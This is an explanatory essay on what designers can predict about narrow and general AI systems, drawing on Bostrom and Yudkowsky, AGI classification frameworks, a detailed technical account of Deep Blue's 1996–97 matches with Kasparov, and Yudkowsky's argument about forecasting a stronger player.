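# Narrow and General AI: What Their Designers Can and Cannot Predict

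## Narrow systems, general systems and what can be predicted about each

A narrow AI system does one kind of task, such as playing chess or looking for bombs in scans of airline luggage, and is useless for anything else. A general system can take on many kinds of task, including some that its designers never imagined. This matters for safety because designers who cannot foresee what a system will do need another reason to trust it.

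In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter for a Cambridge handbook written before today's chatbots existed, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky use Deep Blue as their example of a narrow system. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not play checkers, let alone drive a car or make a scientific discovery. Bostrom and Yudkowsky consider other animals narrow in much the same way. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can learn to build what the other does, while a human who watches them can learn to build both. Bostrom and Yudkowsky do not call human intelligence truly general, since people are better at some mental tasks than at others. They claim only that it applies far more widely than the intelligence of other animals.

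A machine with that sort of breadth, about as broadly capable as a human or more so, is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who coined it independently in 2001. Many definitions have appeared since, and they differ in how much breadth they require.

### Breadth is a matter of degree

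AI systems can fall anywhere between narrow and general. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess, shogi and Go, is broader than Deep Blue and far narrower than a chatbot. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, sort AI systems on a grid with two dimensions, performance and generality. Performance, or depth, is how well a system does a given task compared with adults who have the relevant skill. Generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a set level of performance. The examples below are their placements from September 2023, which they call approximate.

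| Level | Performance | Narrow (a clearly scoped task or set of tasks) | General (a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, Emerging | equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | none yet |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none yet |
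| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5, Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaZero, AlphaFold, Stockfish | none yet |

Deep Blue ranks three levels higher than ChatGPT in performance, but it is classed as narrow and ChatGPT as general, because performance and breadth are separate measures. A general system's rating is the minimum level it reaches on most tasks. ChatGPT in 2023 was competent at short essays and simple coding, but Morris and colleagues rated it as emerging because it did worse at most other tasks.

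The grid has only two columns for breadth, which is a weakness for anyone interested in breadth. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection that this turns generality into a yes-or-no property. Their own paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), proposes five levels of generality. Morris and colleagues do not say which tasks count, or what share of them a system must master to be general. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since individual people's abilities are uneven too.

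*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores AI systems on a percentage scale. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the versatility and proficiency of its thinking. The researchers drew ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard psychological model of human abilities, and gave each a tenth of the total score. GPT-4, a language model (a neural network trained to predict text and then, usually, to follow instructions), scored 27%. GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. The scores vary widely across abilities, a pattern the researchers call "jagged". GPT-5 earned all ten points each for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories.

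Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights are a choice, and that a total score can hide a severe gap. A system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would function like a person with amnesia. Deep Blue would presumably score about zero, since it could not read the questions. As of October 2026, there is no agreement on where the newest models belong on any such scale. According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, analysts at the research firm Forrester class OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, as an early form of competent AGI, while the AGI Society finds the published evidence insufficient to call it AGI.

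Breadth is also different from independence. Bostrom linked the two in an earlier paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He thought that a specialised superintelligence might be able to think only about a restricted set of problems, whereas a general one would make its own plans and might be better thought of as an autonomous agent. Morris and colleagues treat capability and autonomy separately. They list six levels of autonomy, from a human who does everything to an AI that acts entirely by itself, and argue that greater capability makes the higher levels possible without obliging anyone to use them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues also leaves out autonomy.

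A system's breadth of knowledge and its ability to act seem worth distinguishing. A chatbot that answers questions and an agent that takes a series of actions with tools can run on the same model. They then have the same breadth of knowledge, but the agent's makers have much more to foresee.

### Five things a designer might predict

To call a system predictable means little until one says which fact about it is in question. At least five different facts could be, and chess supplies an example of each. (The seventy games in the last row are an illustration, not a measurement.)

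| What one predicts | What it means | A prediction about a chess program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Range of action | everything the system is able to do in its setting | It will make legal chess moves and do nothing else. |
| Single act | the particular move, answer or step in a particular situation | It will meet this attack on its king by moving the rook. |
| Result | how things end, judged by the goal | It will win this game. |
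| Aim | the criterion by which the system in fact selects its acts | It will pick the move that leads to the highest-scoring positions. |
| Average rate | how often something happens over many runs | It will win about seventy of a hundred games against this opponent. |

Aim is the easiest of these to misread, because it means what the program in fact pursues, which may differ from what its programmer intended. Suppose a programmer wants a chess program to win, but writes a scoring rule that overvalues the queen. The program's aim is a high score, and in some games it will keep its queen while its king's defences collapse. Someone who knew only the programmer's intention would predict those games wrongly.

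Burnell and colleagues make a related distinction between what a system can do and what it will tend to do. They call these tendencies propensities, including a system's willingness to take risks and its usual ways of solving problems. Their framework measures ten mental faculties and leaves propensities to other tests. From a perfect score on all ten, a designer would therefore learn a lot about what the system can do but very little about what it would aim to do.

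They also warn that a present-day system can produce very different results when given the same task several times, especially if the task is complex and has many steps. A tester can therefore know the average success rate quite well and still be wrong about the next run. The rate gives a probability for that run only if the run resembles the earlier ones. For example, a record of a hundred chess games against club players is a poor guide to a game against a grandmaster.

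### The toaster and the reactor

Engineers often work by imagining what could happen and preparing for it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe how the designers of a nuclear reactor picture specific events inside the plant, such as a valve or computer failing or the core heating up. The designers then make sure that none of these events ends in catastrophe. A toaster designer does the same on a smaller scale, picturing what the heating element will do to bread.

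The toaster's purpose, making toast, exists only in the designer's mind. No part of the machine represents that purpose or checks whether what is in the slot fits it. If someone puts a cloth in, the element heats up just as it would for bread, and the cloth may catch fire. The toaster is still working as designed, but the designer did not foresee this situation or its side effect.

A toaster's maker can predict nearly everything about it except who will put what into it. The toaster can do very little, the position of the lever determines each action, and the maker can work out the result for any object that comes to mind. A toaster has no aim, since nothing in it selects among possible actions. The weakness of working out results situation by situation is that the designers may miss some situations. A reactor is safe against the failures its engineers thought of, but only luck or generous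 margins protect it against others.

### From Deep Blue to a general system, in three steps

Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that the makers of even a narrow AI program depart from this way of designing things, and that the makers of a general one depart from it much further.

They first argue that a program stronger than its makers cannot be a list of moves that the makers chose. Deep Blue's programmers could never have written down a good move for every position the machine could meet. If a typical position allows thirty legal moves, the first five moves by each side give 30<sup>10</sup> lines of play, or about 590 trillion. Even a finished list would have contained only the programmers' own ideas of a good move, so a machine that followed it could not have played better than they could. Since they were not world champions, it would have lost to Kasparov. This needs a small qualification, because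 a programmer could spend a week on each entry, and the list would then play better than the programmer does with a clock running. But it still could not play better than the programmer's best considered judgment.

Deep Blue's programmers gave up the ability to predict what Bostrom and Yudkowsky call its "local, specific game behavior", such as its reply to a particular attack on its king. They were still justifiably confident that its moves would tend to steer the game towards positions that count as won under the rules of chess. Deep Blue searched ahead through possible continuations and worked out the link between a move and its consequences more accurately than its programmers could, which is why they could expect a good move but could not name it in advance.

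Two ways of describing good behaviour are in play at this point. A local specification names the acts themselves: in this position, move the rook. A non-local specification names the consequences that the acts should have: make whichever move leads to a won game. One can write the difference down. A local specification is a table that gives an approved act *a* for each situation *s*. A non-local specification approves *a* in *s* whenever

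outcome(*s*, *a*) ∈ *W*,

where *W* is the set of acceptable outcomes. This takes one line where the table would take trillions, but a machine that cannot estimate outcome(*s*, *a*) can do nothing with it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky make that a condition. Designers can build a non-local specification into a system only if the system itself works out the consequences of what it does. Deep Blue did so for chess moves. A toaster cannot do so for toast.

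A system that acts in many domains may have no local specification of good behaviour at all. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare it with the way people get food. Humans do millions of different things to feed themselves, few of which evolution directly fitted us for. These activities share a purpose, but no compact description of the movements covers them all. People have also walked on the Moon, though their ancestors never dealt with anything like a vacuum. The designer of a machine that general faces thousands of contexts, including some that neither designers nor users pictured and some that no human has yet met. Nobody can list the safe acts for contexts that nobody has thought of, so the designer has to fall back on a non-local description such as "X such that the consequence of X is not harmful to humans".

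Bostrom and Yudkowsky acknowledge that such an assurance would sound strange. They imagine an engineer who promises that his airplane's design is very, very safe but has no idea how it will fly, whether by flapping its wings or inflating itself with helium. Still, they find it hard to see what other guarantee anyone could give for a general intelligence working on unforeseen problems. They also insist on some way to tell a trustworthy assurance from mere hope. They conclude that one would have to verify what the system is trying to do, because nobody can check its behaviour in every context.

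The formula above is harder to apply to the open world than to chess. The rules of chess supply everything it needs: the possible acts, the exact effect of each on the board, and the set *W* of won games. No such rules define "not harmful to humans", so someone has to provide a model of the world that forecasts consequences well enough and a test of harm that people accept. Deep Blue shows that designers can have good grounds for confidence about where a system's acts will lead without knowing what those acts will be, but it cannot settle whether they can have such grounds for a general system.

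### What the makers of a narrow program know

Bostrom and Yudkowsky's main example, Deep Blue, was a narrow system that its programmers could predict only in part. They do not argue that narrow systems are predictable and general ones are not. The programmers could not predict Deep Blue's individual moves, but they could still predict important things about it. They knew its range of action, because the rules of chess fixed it, and its aim, because they had built the criterion by which it chose its moves. They knew the result of a game only as a probability, because moves that tend towards a win can still lose a particular game, and how often they do depends on the opponent.

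Even the claim about the aim holds most firmly for handwritten programs. When a system acquires its behaviour through training, its makers know what they rewarded, but they have to find out what it actually selects for.

A chess program's safety comes less from its being narrow than from the harmlessness of chess moves. Even chess has no compact local specification of good moves, or the programmers could have used it. It does have a local specification of harmless moves, since every legal move is harmless to everyone outside the game. Deep Blue's makers could therefore know that its next move would injure nobody, even if they had no idea what the move would be. Designers of a narrow system whose acts affect people have no such assurance.

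Before turning to general systems, Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a bank that uses a machine learning algorithm to recommend mortgage applications for approval. The bank withholds applicants' race from the algorithm, but the approval rate for black applicants still falls steadily. When someone submits ten applications of apparently equal merit, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones. If the algorithm is a complicated neural network, finding out why may be nearly impossible. If its design is more transparent, an auditor might discover that it relies on the addresses of applicants who were born or once lived in poor areas.

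The program in this story can only approve or reject each application. The bank was still wrong about the program's aim, and no single rejection would have revealed the mistake, because the pattern appears only in the average rate for each group. Yet a few paragraphs later, Bostrom and Yudkowsky write that the safety problems of a system confined to one domain are relatively easy to envisage. They may mean that a bank can list the possible harms in advance, and the list would certainly include unfair rejection. But knowing what kind of harm to look for did not tell the bank that its own program was causing it. The trouble came from decisions that mattered to people and a criterion that nobody could see, and both can occur in a system that does only one thing.

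## Deep Blue against Kasparov, 1997

Deep Blue and Garry Kasparov played two six-game matches. Kasparov won the first 4–2 in Philadelphia in February 1996. IBM's engineers then more than doubled the number of chess chips in the machine and redesigned how it scored positions. Deep Blue won the rematch 3.5–2.5 in New York in May 1997, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, a University of Alberta report on the rematch, gives Kasparov's rating at the time as 2820, the highest he had ever reached.

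*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), written by three of the designers, describes how the machine worked in enough detail for a reader to determine which moves the team could have predicted.

### How the machine chose a move

A chess program treats the game as a tree. The current position is the root, each legal move leads to a new position, and each reply branches again. Programmers measure depth in half-moves, each of which is one move by one side. No computer can follow every branch from an ordinary middle-game position to the end of the game. The program therefore stops at some depth and uses its evaluation function, which scores a position without searching further.

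The program then works backwards from those scores, assuming that each side picks the branch that is best for itself. If *V*(*p*) is the value of position *p* for the side to move, then

*V*(*p*) = the largest value of −*V*(*p* after *m*) over all legal moves *m*,

and *V*(*p*) is simply the evaluation function's score wherever the search stops. The minus sign is there because whatever is good for one side is equally bad for the other.

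A small tree shows how this works and how a program can save effort. Suppose White can choose among moves A, B and C, and Black has three replies to each. The scores are in pawns, from White's point of view.

| White's move | Black's first reply | Second reply | Third reply | Value of White's move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | +3 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| B | −4 | not examined | not examined | −4 or worse |
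| C | +4 | +2 | +5 | +2 |

Move A is worth +1, because Black will choose the reply that leaves White with the lowest score. Black's first reply to B already holds White to −4. The program skips the other two replies because they can't raise B's value, and White can get +1 from A. C is worth +2, so White plays it.

Programmers call this method alpha-beta pruning. Alpha is the score that the side to move can already be sure of, and beta is the limit that the opponent can impose. The program abandons a branch once it falls outside those bounds. Pruning never changes the search's result, but the amount of work it saves depends on the order in which the program examines moves. If it had started with B, it would have had to score all nine positions. Deep Blue's chips therefore examined captures first, beginning with low-value pieces taking high-value ones.

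The saving depends on the order in which the program examines moves. With thirty legal moves in every position, a tree two half-moves deep has 900 final positions. In the best case, the program scores all thirty replies to the best move and one refuting reply to each of the other twenty-nine moves, for a total of 59. For an even depth *d*, the best case is 2 × 30<sup>*d*/2</sup> − 1 positions instead of 30<sup>*d*</sup>. At twelve half-moves, that is about 1.5 billion positions instead of 530 million billion. Real programs fall in between, since they cannot know the best order in advance.

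Deep Blue had 480 chess chips, each able to search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. Thirty ordinary processors controlled them. One of these, the master, searched the first few half-moves and passed the resulting positions to the others, which searched a few more and handed the rest to the chips. In searches longer than a minute, the machine averaged 126 million positions a second during the 1997 match. At that speed, searching every line of play to twelve half-moves would take more than 130 years, or about twelve seconds if the machine skipped as many lines as it safely could. In three minutes, Deep Blue reached an average full-width depth of 12.2 half-moves, meaning that it covered every line to that depth except those it could safely skip.

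Nobody knew at the outset how well a machine that fast would play. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chips, recalls one of his original goals for Deep Thought, an earlier machine, in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999). He wanted to see what would happen if he made a machine like Belle, a strong chess computer of the time, about a thousand times faster.

### Searching some lines much further

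Twelve half-moves are six moves by each side, and strong players often calculate further than that. The team had learned this when Mike Valvo beat Deep Thought in a correspondence match by searching significantly deeper than the machine. Deep Blue therefore searched every line to a minimum depth, to guard against simple mistakes, and searched some lines much further. Campbell and colleagues estimate that these extensions typically reduced its full-width depth by two half-moves.

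Deep Blue mostly extended forcing lines, in which a player has few reasonable replies. A move could earn credit if it was much better than every alternative, was the only legal way out of check, or answered a serious threat. The program kept a separate credit total for each side and began to use the credit when a total rose above two half-moves. A total of 2.5 extended the search by one half-move and a total of 3.25 extended it by two, and the program then subtracted the same amount from the other side's total. A single forced reply therefore changed little, but a series of them made the search deeper. Extending every forced reply in full would have made the search effectively endless.

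Campbell and colleagues tested the effect on two positions from the 1997 match, using Deep Blue Jr., a small version with 24 chips. They estimate that the longest lines in a search with a nominal depth of twelve half-moves reached between 29 and 40 half-moves. The designers had written the rule for earning credit but had not chosen those lines themselves.

### A score with 8,000 parts

Deep Blue's evaluation function was essentially a weighted sum:

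*E*(*p*) = *w*<sub>1</sub>*f*<sub>1</sub>(*p*) + *w*<sub>2</sub>*f*<sub>2</sub>(*p*) + … + *w*<sub>*n*</sub>*f*<sub>*n*</sub>(*p*), with *n* about 8,000.

Each *f* is a feature that the chips could recognise, and each *w* is the value the team gave it. The simplest features were a particular piece on a particular square. Others combined several facts. For rooks, the program checked how many stood on each file, or column of squares, whether pawns of either colour were in the way, which enemy pieces guarded the far end and how close the file was to the centre. That gives 192 combinations for each side, each with its own value. Some values also changed with the number of pieces left on the board, which the formula does not show. King safety, for example, counted for much less in an endgame.

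The designers set most of the values by hand. Murray Campbell, who worked mainly on the evaluation function, describes how they adjusted these values in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006). Grandmaster Joel Benjamin came in every day, played against the machine and reported any suspicious move it played or considered. Campbell then had to find the cause. Sometimes the search was at fault, sometimes the evaluation, and sometimes Benjamin was wrong and the move was good.

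Deep Blue was therefore built to reach positions with a high score. Its makers wrote the scoring rule but did not know all its effects. Using an automated tool, they found that the values for pawns sheltering a king were systematically too low, and they raised those values before the rematch. Campbell and colleagues nonetheless describe the tuning as far from complete.

### The moves the team could have named in advance

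At the start of a game, Deep Blue could take its moves from an opening book of about 4,000 positions. Benjamin and three other grandmasters wrote it by hand, and the team checked every position by running the machine overnight. Before each game, the team chose which openings Deep Blue would use and put any late changes in a small "override" book. The book specified Deep Blue's behavior locally, position by position, so as long as the game stayed in the book, anyone with a copy could have named the machine's next move. But Kasparov could take the game out of the book by playing an unusual move, and none of the preparation aimed specifically at him came up in the 1997 match.

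Deep Blue's moves were harder to predict from its second, "extended" book, which drew on 700,000 grandmaster games and gave each move a bonus based on how often, how recently and how successfully strong players had used it. If a move had a bonus of ten points, Deep Blue would choose it over any alternative that scored up to ten points better in the search. The bonus could be as large as half a pawn. When one move's bonus far exceeded the others, Deep Blue could play it without searching. In game 2 of the rematch, the handwritten book supplied the first nine moves and the extended book influenced the next ten or so.

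For the endgame, Deep Blue had databases that covered every position with five or fewer pieces and some with six. One bit per position recorded whether it was lost. Someone with the databases could therefore predict the result under perfect play but not always the move, because Deep Blue used its ordinary scores to choose among drawn positions. The databases had little effect on the match, in which only game 4 came close to needing them.

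Most of the important moves came from neither source, so the team depended on the search for them. Campbell and colleagues report that the search was non-deterministic, so the same position could produce different searches. Small differences in timing could change which processor received which job. The paper does not trace how this could alter a move, but one likely way is that a processor's result arrived in time for another search to use it in one run and too late in the next. Deep Blue also normally played its current best move when its time ran out, so a slightly slower search could have ended on a different move. Campbell told the Computer History Museum that the machine might play differently because of completely random factors.

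The programmers therefore could not fully predict Deep Blue's next move, both because they could not calculate as far as it did and because its choice was not entirely fixed beforehand. Even an identical machine, given the same position and the same time, might have played a different move. The team did not consider this variability a major problem for Deep Blue's chess, but it made debugging much harder. When an engineer reran a position to find out how a strange move had arisen, the second run might produce a different search.

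### Move 44 of game 1

The strangest move of the match came at the end of the first game. Kasparov, playing White, had two advanced pawns side by side, which a chess column in The Independent judged were always going to win him the game. On move 44 he pushed one of them. Deep Blue could have given check with a rook on f5, but it moved the rook to d1, where it did nothing to stop the pawns. Kasparov pushed the other pawn and won.

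Campbell later told the statistician Nate Silver that a bug had produced this move, as Silver recounts in his book *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). An article about the book, reposted on the blog Uses of Technology (2012), gives Campbell's view that the move "may have made Kasparov misunderstand the capabilities of Deep Blue." According to Campbell, Kasparov did not think of a bug. Silver argues that the move was so bad that Kasparov took it for a good one and concluded that Deep Blue could see much further than he could.

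The accounts differ on what the bug did. In the version from Silver's interview, Deep Blue picked a move at random. MacSurfer, a news site, describes this as a fallback for when the program could not choose one. According to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, a glitch prevented the machine from selecting one of the moves it had analysed.

Hsu's memoir, *Behind Deep Blue*, gives a different account. A chess-forum contributor, BB+, quotes the passage in *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?* Hsu writes there that Deep Blue was going to play the rook check, but the bug made it play the losing move instead. The quoted passage doesn't mention a random choice. The same bug had cost Deep Blue Jr. a pawn in a training match against the grandmaster Larry Christiansen. It had troubled the team for over a month when Joseph Hoane, the team's third main designer,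 fixed it on the night after game 1.

Hsu's version seems more reliable on the mechanism, because he names the intended move, the earlier game and the engineer who made the repair. In Silver's version, the engineers believed they had already fixed the bug, which fits Hsu's remark that Hoane "finally" did so. The two versions may describe the same fault, if Deep Blue chose the check, failed to play it and played an arbitrary legal move instead. In neither version did the search recommend moving the rook to d1.

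The bug probably made no difference to the result of that game. *The Man vs. The Machine documentary* (Friedel, 2014) reprints a 1997 analysis by the grandmaster John Nunn. Nunn marks a king move to e3 as a good answer to the rook check, and in that variation White still turns a pawn into a queen. Frederic Friedel, who had been Kasparov's computer adviser, leaves readers to judge whether Silver is right about the effect on Kasparov.

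If Silver is right, Kasparov made a reasonable mistake: he saw a purpose where there was none. Campbell told the Computer History Museum that the Deep Blue team often made the opposite mistake. When the machine played a move that looked plainly wrong, the designers would assume a bug, then find after a long investigation that every other move lost or made the position much worse. As the programs improved, he said, a strange move was almost always a good move. Anyone who followed that rule would usually have been right, but in game 1 they would have looked for a deep plan behind a software error.

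### Moves 36 and 37 of game 2

Deep Blue played White in the second game and had a strong position. On move 36 it could have moved its queen to b6 and won two pawns, but it exchanged pawns on b5 instead (axb5). On move 37 it again passed up the queen move and played its bishop to e4 (Be4).

The bishop move to e4 blocked Kasparov's only real hope as Black, which was to push his pawn from e5 to e4. That push would have freed his own bishop and given his queen a way into White's position. Nunn's analysis, which Friedel reprints, shows that it would have given Black considerable counterplay if White had gone after the two pawns. Nunn remarked that most programs of the day, including Fritz and Hiarcs, two of the strongest, took the material immediately. He wondered whether Deep Blue had rejected it because of very deep analysis or some subtle programming.

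Kasparov and many others thought that passing up a certain gain to stop a future threat was too sophisticated for a computer, and he alleged that a grandmaster had intervened during the game. He also asked for the machine's detailed logs. According to The Conversation, IBM did not release them until after it had decommissioned Deep Blue, which did not ease the suspicion.

Deep Blue's design offers some support for both of Nunn's suggestions. The position just before move 37 is one of two that Campbell and colleagues used to test the search extensions. Deep Blue Jr., which had one-twentieth as many chips as the machine that faced Kasparov, searched its longest lines from that position to an estimated 29 to 39 half-moves.

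The evaluation function also contained a feature that Campbell and colleagues describe as critically important in game 2. A rook normally gains little from a file blocked by its own pawn, but if that pawn could capture an enemy pawn, Deep Blue gave the rook about half the value of an open file. Campbell and colleagues do not say which moves this affected. But from move 25 until the exchange on move 36, both of Deep Blue's rooks stood behind a pawn that could capture on b5, so the feature must have contributed to its evaluations for much of the game.

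Campbell told the Computer History Museum that by 2005 computers could reproduce practically every move Deep Blue had played, given enough time, and that they played some of the suspicious moves almost at once. Kasparov's case rested on the belief that a computer could not have found those moves, and that belief was wrong. A grandmaster could also have found them, so the later results do not prove that nobody intervened.

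Grandmasters had helped Deep Blue before the games by writing its opening book and criticising its play. IBM's company history page *Deep Blue* quotes the team's manager, C. J. Tan, as saying that Kasparov had prepared to play a computer, but the team had programmed it to play like a grandmaster.

Later reports sometimes combined the two episodes. The technology writer Klint Finley described the refined move that made people suspect human help and then wrote that one of the designers had attributed it to a bug, but Campbell's story was about the rook move in game 1. The mix-up matters because the explanations are nearly opposite. A software fault produced the rook move, which was pointless but may have looked profound. The move in game 2 was a good one that looked human, and it came from the search and the evaluation function. An opponent at the board would have found both moves surprising,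 and could have told them apart only with a record of the machine's calculations or a good imitation of them.

Deep Blue also made a serious mistake in game 2 when it moved its king to f1 on move 44. According to Nunn's analysis, moving it to h1 would have won. Kasparov resigned a move later, but he could have moved his queen to e3 and drawn by perpetual check, an endless series of checks the opponent cannot escape. His friends told him about the draw the next morning. He may have trusted the machine's calculation too much to look for a way out, but a player who has been under pressure for hours can miss such a line against any opponent.

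### Was the programmers' confidence justified?

Bostrom and Yudkowsky write that Deep Blue's programmers were justifiably confident that its moves would tend to lead to won positions. The two matches against Kasparov are weaker evidence for this than they look, and the 1997 result does not prove it.

The team went into the 1996 match with chips that had arrived three weeks earlier and software that it had not fully debugged. Programming errors caused crashes during the match. Deep Blue won the first game and was tied with Kasparov after four, then lost the last two. In the fifth game, the team had turned down Kasparov's offer of a draw because it misjudged the position.

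Both of Deep Blue's wins in 1997 need some qualification. Kasparov missed a draw in game 2. If he had found it and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3. The Spectator (1997) reported that he gained a strategic edge in games 3, 4 and 5, but that Deep Blue overcame it each time through calculation. Later analysis found that he had missed a win in game 5.

Game 6 lasted only nineteen moves, and its outcome depended heavily on the opening. Kasparov chose a line of the Caro-Kann Defence and moved a pawn to h6 on move 7. A columnist in The Independent called this a known trap and thought he had simply forgotten to move his bishop first. The Spectator described the line as virtually hopeless for Black and noted that Kasparov had dismissed it in his own writing. Deep Blue gave up a knight on e6 and got an overwhelming attack.

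Kasparov later said he had played the line to steer Deep Blue away from positions it played well. He knew about the sacrifice but reasoned that a computer would not give up a knight without a concrete gain. That prediction would have been fair for a program that relied on search alone. But the sacrifice was standard opening theory, and Deep Blue's books let it follow opening theory even when its search found no reward. Campbell and colleagues do not say where the move came from, but one of the books probably supplied or at least favoured it. If so, the sacrifice that decided the match, which human players had discovered, was one of the few important moves that the programmers could have named in advance.

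Six games are also too few to show which player was stronger. If two equal players draw half their games on average and are equally likely to win the rest, a match is equivalent to twelve tosses of a fair coin, with half a point for every head. A given player would score at least 3.5 points, as Deep Blue did in 1997, in about 39% of matches, and 2 points or fewer, as it did in 1996, in about 19%. The two results are consistent with a machine that improved a lot between the matches, and also with one that was about as strong as Kasparov both times.

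The confidence that Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe is more modest than a prediction that Deep Blue would beat the world champion, and the evidence for it was better. The team had tested the machine's play on a large set of positions and in games against grandmasters. Before the rematch, Deep Blue Jr. beat the grandmasters Christiansen and Michael Rohde by 1.5–0.5 each. Ordinary chess programs had become so easy to beat that the team learned nothing from playing them.

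Campbell gave the Computer History Museum another reason for confidence, saying that chess programs were surprisingly robust and usually did something reasonable even when the code contained horrendous errors. A mistaken value might lead the program toward a worse move, but the search still compared a vast number of continuations and gave heavy weight to pieces lost or won. A list of approved moves lacks this protection, because a wrong entry means a wrong move. The bug in game 1 shows the limit of this robustness, since, if Hsu's account is right, the search chose a sensible move but the program failed to play it.

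In some positions, a high-scoring move was not a good one. In The Independent's *Chess / Deep Blue seizure*, Hsu said that human grandmasters had the advantage in certain kinds of position, and that the team did not yet know how to program them. He would not say which. The article gives its own example, in which White is two rooks behind but Black's pieces are trapped behind a wall of pawns. White cannot lose if he does nothing. Most computers would capture a rook with a pawn, because being one rook behind scores better than being two behind, and would eventually lose when Black broke through. In such a position, searching more accurately for the highest score may only make the program choose the wrong move more reliably.

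The team knew of a similar problem with draws. Some endings are drawn even though one side has an extra pawn, and Deep Blue could not recognise all of them. In the ones it missed, it would have refused every draw and played on for hours. Before the match, the two sides therefore agreed that humans would make its decisions about draws.

The programmers' confidence also depended on the rules of chess staying the same. Campbell said that if someone slightly changed how a pawn moves, a grandmaster would adapt, but Deep Blue would stop working until its engineers reprogrammed it and perhaps built new chips.

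## Deep Blue compared with a random player

Deep Blue's programmers did not know its next move, but their ignorance was very different from that of a gambler who does not know the next number at a roulette wheel. Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) shows the difference with a thought experiment in which Yudkowsky, who describes himself as a very weak chess player, tries to guess Kasparov's moves. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many entries on AI safety, uses Deep Blue instead of Kasparov.

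Suppose an amateur forecasts Deep Blue's moves. In each position she gives every legal move a probability, perhaps 45% for a rook move, 30% for a pawn move and a little for each of the others. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using her probabilities, so in that position it makes the rook move 45% of the time. Her forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but she expects to lose badly to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue easily.

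RandomBlue would play worse than the amateur. All its chess knowledge comes from her, and she would always play the best move she could see, while RandomBlue often plays a different one.

This can happen even if her forecasts are well calibrated, meaning that the moves she rates at 10% occur about one time in ten. Yudkowsky points out that anyone can achieve this without knowing how to play well. A forecaster who gives each of 37 legal moves a probability of 1/37 is well calibrated, because exactly one of the 37 will occur. Good forecasters also put high probabilities on the moves that then occur, which takes skill. If the amateur is well calibrated but not very skilled, moves she rates at 10% will occur about one time in ten in both programs' games. A tester could not tell the programs apart from those frequencies alone, but could do so within a few games by counting wins.

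### Why the forecasts of the game differ

In some positions, two moves look equally good to the amateur, but one wins and the other loses. She gives each a probability of 50%. If Deep Blue can search far enough to find the winning move, she expects it to win, but she gives RandomBlue only an even chance. She is unsure what Deep Blue will play only because she doesn't know which move wins. If someone told her, she could predict Deep Blue's move, but she would know no more than before about RandomBlue's. RandomBlue would get ten such positions right in a row about once in a thousand attempts.

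This may seem to break the rules of probability, because the result of a chess game depends on nothing but the moves. If *m*<sub>1</sub>, *m*<sub>2</sub> and so on are the moves of a game, then

*P*(game) = *P*(*m*<sub>1</sub>) × *P*(*m*<sub>2</sub> given *m*<sub>1</sub>) × *P*(*m*<sub>3</sub> given *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub>) × …

The probability of a win is the sum of *P*(game) over all the games that end in a win. If the amateur's move forecasts for the two programs are the same in every position, they imply the same probability of a win for both. If she could calculate these sums, she would have to change her mind about something. Presumably she would change her forecasts of Deep Blue's moves, because once she knew which moves lose, she would stop expecting Deep Blue to play them.

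The amateur can't calculate the sums. Even if she spread her belief evenly over three moves by her opponent at each of 40 turns, and knew how she would reply to each, there would be 3<sup>40</sup>, or about 1.2 × 10<sup>19</sup>, courses of play. Checking just the final position of each would take about 3,000 years at 126 million positions a second, Deep Blue's average speed in its longer searches. Both Arbital and Yudkowsky attribute the difference between the two forecasts to a lack of logical omniscience, meaning that nobody knows everything that follows from what they believe.

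She can forecast RandomBlue's results without following all those lines, because its errors come from separate random draws. If it has a 10% chance of a serious error at each turn, it gets through 40 turns unharmed with probability 0.9<sup>40</sup>, or about 1.5%. Small changes in the error rate make a big difference:

| Chance of a serious error at each turn | Chance of 40 turns without one |
| --- | --- |
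| 10% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 13% |
| 1% | 67% |
| 0.1% | 96% |

The same calculation would be wrong for Deep Blue. She may also think there is a 10% chance that it will play a move that looks to her like a serious error, but if it does, she has probably misjudged the move.

How well RandomBlue plays therefore depends on who wrote its list. A reader of Yudkowsky's post imagined a version in which Kasparov forecasts his own moves, and expected it to be extremely strong, but didn't offer a proof. If a forecaster always gave Deep Blue's actual move a probability of 100%, RandomBlue would play the same moves as Deep Blue.

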